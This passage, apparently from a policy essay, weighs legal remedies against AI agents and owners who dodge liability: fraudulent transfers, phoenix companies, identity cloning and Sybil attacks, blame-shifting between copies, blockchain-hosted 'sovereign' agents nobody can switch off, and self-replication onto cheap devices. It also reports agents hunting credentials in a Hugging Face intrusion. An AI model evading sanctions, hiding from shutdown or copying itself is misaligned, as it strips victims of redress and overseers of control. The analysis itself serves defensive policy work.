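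Arbel and colleagues also expect that running a business through huge numbers of entities would be awkward, and point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T would need people to keep each subsidiary's books. Agents could do that work themselves, so running many entities may not stay awkward.

Compulsory insurance is a better answer because the premium depends on the risk. If the company in the earlier example split into ten, each with a tenth of the risk, its fair premium of $40,000 would become ten premiums of $4,000, and the owner would save nothing. Making owners pay whatever their companies can't would also remove the benefit of splitting.

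### Emptying the account before judgment

A debtor called Pierce tried this in England. While one creditor was suing him, he secretly signed over all his goods to another creditor, Twyne, but kept his sheep and went on shearing and marking them as his own. In *Twyne's Case* (1601), the court held that the transfer was fraudulent.

Most American states have adopted some version of a uniform law on such transfers, now called the Uniform Voidable Transactions Act. It gives a creditor two main ways to undo a transfer, usually for up to four years. The creditor can prove that the debtor meant to cheat or delay creditors, which courts infer from signs such as secrecy or a gift to a relative. Or, without proving intent, the creditor can show that the debtor received much less than the property was worth and was left insolvent or with too little money for its business.

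The test that doesn't require intent works well for AI agents. Suppose the A-corp with $20,000 learns of the supplier's claim, and its AI manager sends the money to another of the owner's companies and gets nothing in return. The supplier can ask a court to reverse the payment even if no human ordered it and nobody can say what the manager intended. The supplier counts as a creditor from the time of the loss, so it doesn't need to have won its case first.

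The law works less well if the manager passes the money through fifty accounts in several countries. Anyone who received it in good faith and gave fair value can keep it, and the lawyers would cost more than $20,000. English courts can freeze a defendant's assets before trial without warning, though even a quick court order takes hours. The US Supreme Court held in *Grupo Mexicano* (1999) that federal courts generally can't freeze assets before trial for a claimant who only wants damages, though state procedures sometimes allow it.

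The agent can't move money held in escrow, so no one has to recover it later. Escrow is also the only one of these remedies that helps when the company never had much money or has spent it on computing at a fair price, because then there is no improper transfer to undo.

### Closing one company and opening another

A phoenix company takes over the business of a failed company but leaves its debts behind. Leibo and colleagues compare this to an agent that is sanctioned, then clones itself and obtains new credentials.

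A company that buys another's assets doesn't ordinarily take on its debts. Under the doctrine of successor liability, though, American courts make the buyer pay if it agreed to, if the sale was really a merger, if the buyer merely continues the old company, or if the parties arranged the sale to escape the debts. To decide whether the buyer continues the old company, courts usually look for the same owners and managers.

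California's highest court went further in *Ray v. Alad* (1977). A man fell from a ladder whose manufacturer had sold its business and dissolved. The buyer had kept the factory, the staff, the name and the product line. The court held the buyer liable for defects in the old company's ladders, partly because it was benefiting from the old company's reputation. Most states have not followed the decision.

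When a company goes into insolvent liquidation, English law generally bars its directors from running another business under the same or a similar name for five years. A director who breaks this rule commits a crime and becomes personally liable for the new company's debts.

A business run by agents may be able to change its name without losing customers, because their software may check only price and credentials. Courts would have to check whether the customer accounts and the agent's stored memory, instructions and any specialised training carried over from the old business. Using the same commercial AI model should not count as evidence of continuity, since thousands of unrelated firms license it.

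Litigation would still be slow if the owner opened a new company every month. A registrar could act faster by refusing to register a new agent group for anyone with an unpaid judgment, but the owner would then look for someone else to sign the registration form.

### Whether a fresh copy should inherit the old one's liabilities

Leibo and colleagues describe two ways to tell a new agent from the continuation of an old one. Under the first, an agent is new if it starts from default settings, keeps nothing from its predecessor's memory and has its own keys. Under the second, an agent inherits its creator's reputation and may struggle to find a supervisor willing to share the risk. They also suggest that a sanctioned operator might be allowed to create only agents on probation.

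The answer should differ for debts and restrictions. If the retailer owes the supplier $2 million, it still owes the money after deleting the purchasing agent. Making the replacement liable too would help the supplier only if the replacement had assets. But if suppliers have suspended the agent to prevent another accident, the retailer could get around the suspension by deleting the agent and starting it again.

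| Who starts the copy | What the copy carries over | Who owes the old debts | Old restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same owner | Memory and instructions | The owner | Apply in full |
| Same owner | Only the weights | The owner | Probation until the owner shows that it has fixed the cause |
| Buyer of the business | Memory, instructions and customer accounts | The old owner, and the buyer if it is a legal successor | Apply in full |
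| Unrelated customer | Only the weights | The old owner | Don't apply, unless the weights caused the harm |

If the weights caused the harm, every copy is as dangerous as the first, whoever runs it, and the developer should have to fix the model or warn its customers. An evasive owner won't have kept the records needed to find the cause, so a regulator could assume that the fault carries over to the owner's next agent until the owner proves otherwise.

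Restrictions shouldn't last forever. A retailer that has replaced its careless login with tokens that grant only limited access is safer than before, and it would have less reason to make that change if the old record stayed with its agents permanently.

### Moving to a lenient country

LoPucki, who wanted to ban companies run by algorithms, expected their owners to register them wherever the rules were weakest. Shipowners have done the same with their vessels for generations. But a 1992 convention on oil pollution requires member countries to ensure that any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil has insurance before it enters or leaves their ports, wherever it is registered. Victims can sue the insurer directly.

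A large market could likewise let foreign agents trade only if they have insurance and are listed on a register it accepts. Arbel and colleagues cite the Basel Accords on bank capital as a model for agreeing on minimum standards, and think rules in a few major economies would encourage others to follow.

But a tanker is easy to see and can't unload without a port. An agent needs only an internet connection and can pose as a local customer, so each business that deals with it has to make the checks a port would make. The system doesn't always work even for ships. Since 2022, hundreds of old tankers have carried Russian oil despite Western sanctions, many with insurance that outsiders can't verify.

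### New names and borrowed names

There is much less evidence about how agents themselves might evade the rules. Investigators found that the agents that broke into Hugging Face hunted for credentials and passed work to one another. That agents will change their identity to avoid a penalty is still a prediction, partly because almost nobody penalises agents yet.

Leibo and colleagues note that people struggle to shed a bad reputation because it is hard to change their bodies and social ties, whereas an agent can do the equivalent with almost no effort. They cite *The Sybil Attack* (2002), in which John Douceur of Microsoft Research showed how hard it is to stop one participant in a network from posing as many.

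Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, one participant can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions. Suppose a network gives each newcomer a puzzle that keeps an ordinary computer busy for a minute. If all the newcomers take it in the same minute, someone with twelve times the computing power can pass as twelve participants. If they take it at different times, one ordinary computer can pass as any number. Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers also fails once enough of the members are fakes. Copying makes the problem worse for AI agents, because an exact copy will pass any test of ability that the original passed.

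A registrar therefore has to check something that an agent can't copy, such as a human owner's identity or a sum of money. If each new agent group had to deposit $5,000 and lost it after serious misconduct, its owner would have to pay another $5,000 to start again under a new identity. That would deter an agent that makes $500 from each fraud but not one that makes $50,000. Probation could partly address this by limiting what new agents may spend. The drawback, which Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick identified in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), is that when names are free, everyone has to distrust newcomers, including the honest ones.

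An agent could also use somebody else's identity. Leibo and colleagues fear a market in which poor people sell their digital identities to AIs, and suggest making those identities non-transferable. That would prevent sales but not rentals, because the holder could keep the credential and sign whatever the agent asked. Criminals similarly pay to use other people's bank accounts.

The law could make people who lend their names answer for what agents do under those names, and protect people who promptly report that their names were stolen. American law similarly limits a debit cardholder's loss to $50 if they report a stolen card within two business days. But someone who rents out a name for $100 probably can't pay $2 million, so the registrar would also have to limit each agent's spending to what the money or insurance behind its name could cover.

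### Passing on the work or the blame

Agents can already hire people outside the group. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where agents post physical tasks such as taking a photograph or tasting food. One agent asked for someone to bring its user a Pepsi at a Barcelona club. Some users call the site a scam, and Krook treats it as a prototype.

Krook predicts that an agent could divide a crime into errands and tell each worker only what they need to know. A worker who doesn't know about the crime is generally innocent, and the person who used the worker is normally guilty. For crimes that no human knew about, Krook would make users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and punish anyone who knowingly bypasses an AI's safeguards. Strict liability might cover a courier who carries sealed packages for an anonymous client, but is unlikely to cover someone who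 photographs a building.

Under civil law's rule on independent contractors, a company can already avoid liability by hiring outsiders. Legislators could extend the rule's exception for dangerous work, so that the retailer stayed liable for certain tasks whoever did them. The retailer would then have a reason to check the contractor's insurance.

One copy might also take the blame for another, as Anna did for Betty. A copy that is about to end loses nothing by confessing. If the owner pays for whatever any copy does, a false confession gains the group nothing unless it blames another firm's agent or hides a fault that the owner would otherwise have to repair. Courts should therefore compare an agent's account with records that its owner doesn't control.

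### Agents that nobody can switch off

*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) explains how some agents run on systems designed so that no single person can stop them. A blockchain, a record that thousands of independent computers maintain, holds the agent's money and runs the programs that pay its bills. The agent runs on computers that strangers rent out through an online market, in a sealed part of the chip where even the computer's owner can't see what the agent is doing or read its private keys.

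Everyone involved then has a reason to disclaim responsibility. The cable company carries encrypted traffic, the blockchain's operators process every valid payment, the computer's owner can't see the job, and the chip maker can't look inside. Hu and Rong write that accountability "systematically evaporates as one traces the stack".

There are small examples of agents that operate with some independence. Agents on a platform called Spore.fun hold their own funds, raise money by issuing digital tokens, and create successors, and Hu and Rong report that even the original developers can't shut them down. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) notes that some of these agents have survived and others have died out under market pressure. Another agent, Truth Terminal, obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen through its social media account. It was less independent than the Spore.fun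 agents because the platform X could have suspended the account.

Somebody may be responsible for an agent even if nobody can stop it. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, people put agents on these systems to make money, and the human principal sets the objective, holds the owner keys and takes the surplus. A court could make that person pay for the harm, and could treat starting an unstoppable agent as careless in itself. This approach fails if the principal is dead or anonymous.

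Hu and Rong accept that such agents still depend on people to buy their tokens, rent them computers and run the blockchain, and that many people acting together might achieve what no single person can. The history of Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where money came from, supports both points. In August 2022, the US Treasury banned Americans from using it. For a time, most new entries on the blockchain came through services that left out its transactions, but the program kept running.

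In November 2024, a federal appeals court held that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by banning the program, because nobody owned its unchangeable code. The Treasury lifted the ban the following March. In August 2025, a jury convicted one of the developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on two other charges. American authorities reduced the program's business but couldn't switch it off.

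### Models that spread to other people's devices

An agent that copied itself onto other people's devices would need no willing partners, and there would be no central point at which to shut it down. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which Anthropic published on 12 October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) forecast that small models may be months away from copying themselves this way onto cheap internet-connected devices. They report that larger models can already copy themselves from start to finish in simplified tests. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match that ability by the end of 2026.

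The test conditions were easier than real life. The researchers removed some security steps, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), and the network was made up of Android devices simulated in software. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. In another experiment, the team ran a small model across 15 real TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model produced less than half a word fragment per second, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (2026).

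Such a system would probably spread slowly, because each copy would take a day or more. Even two million infected devices would have only about as much computing power as 40 high-end AI chips. Internet providers might also notice large files moving between devices that don't normally communicate, and could isolate the affected customers.

The incidents so far have been different. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* points out that the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion did not copy their weights or try to obtain replacement computing power. Anthropic's models also reached real outside systems during tests, but Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with a partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In earlier tests, Black, Stickland and colleagues found that five leading models posed no credible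 threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly.

Penalties can't deter a system that has no owner and no assets, but they could deter the person who releases it. Lawmakers can also require manufacturers to sell safer devices. Britain, for instance, has banned easily guessed default passwords on new consumer devices since April 2024. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that people should also prepare for a world where self-copying systems "are here to stay".

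### Cutting off money, computers and customers

Most agents that escape their owners or the courts would still need things that other people control. Restricting access to each of these things would make some kinds of evasion harder but leave others possible.

| Chokepoint | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and payment companies | Collecting profits and buying services | Cryptocurrency, and accounts in borrowed names |
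| Cloud companies | Running a large model or many copies | Private computers, markets without identity checks, and hijacked devices |
| Model developers | Using the best commercial models | Models that anyone can download |
| Online platforms | Finding customers and hiring people | Borrowed accounts, and platforms with looser rules |
| Businesses that deal with agents | Trading without registration | Agents that pose as humans, and customers who prefer anonymity |

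Payment controls have the most encouraging record. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues bought goods advertised in spam emails and traced the payments. A few banks handled the payments for about 95% of the spam-advertised medicines, fake luxury goods and software in the study. Sellers could replace a website cheaply, but replacing a bank was much harder. They can now take cryptocurrency instead, although they usually need a bank or exchange to convert it into ordinary money.

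Computing power may be the strongest control on large models. Arbel and colleagues compare stolen weights to DNA in a test tube, because they can do nothing without a computer to run them. The same paper expects sellers of computing power to prefer registered A-corps, because a seller can enforce a contract only against a legal entity. Sellers may care less if an unregistered agent pays in advance, so the law would have to require cloud companies to check that customers are registered. A model small enough to run on a TV box would escape this check because it wouldn't need a cloud company.

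Leibo and colleagues would also use the developers of the leading models as gatekeepers, since these companies are few and easy to identify. A developer could check an agent's credentials and a list of sanctioned agents before letting it use the model. The researchers compare the effect to medieval outlawry, in which courts withdrew the law's protection from an offender. In their version, anyone who served a sanctioned agent would risk a sanction too. A business listed by mistake could lose its suppliers within minutes, so it would need an equally fast way to appeal.

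Making businesses liable when they fail to check would close some of the gaps, if the penalty is large enough. Suppose one unchecked order in 10,000 leads to a $20,000 loss that nobody else can pay. The expected loss is then $2 per unchecked order. A supplier liable for the whole loss would spend 10 cents on a check, but one liable for only 1% of it would skip the check, because its expected cost is 2 cents. Heavy liability may also lead suppliers to turn away small or unfamiliar customers whose papers are in order.

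All these chokepoints work best against owners who want to make money, since they eventually have to spend it. They work less well against an attacker who only wants to cause damage, or an agent that can keep running on very little. Victims of such agents would have nobody to sue. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people hurt by uninsured and untraced drivers, using a levy on motor insurers. A levy on developers or on insurers that cover AI agents could compensate these victims in the same way, though careful companies would then pay for some of the harm caused by reckless ones.
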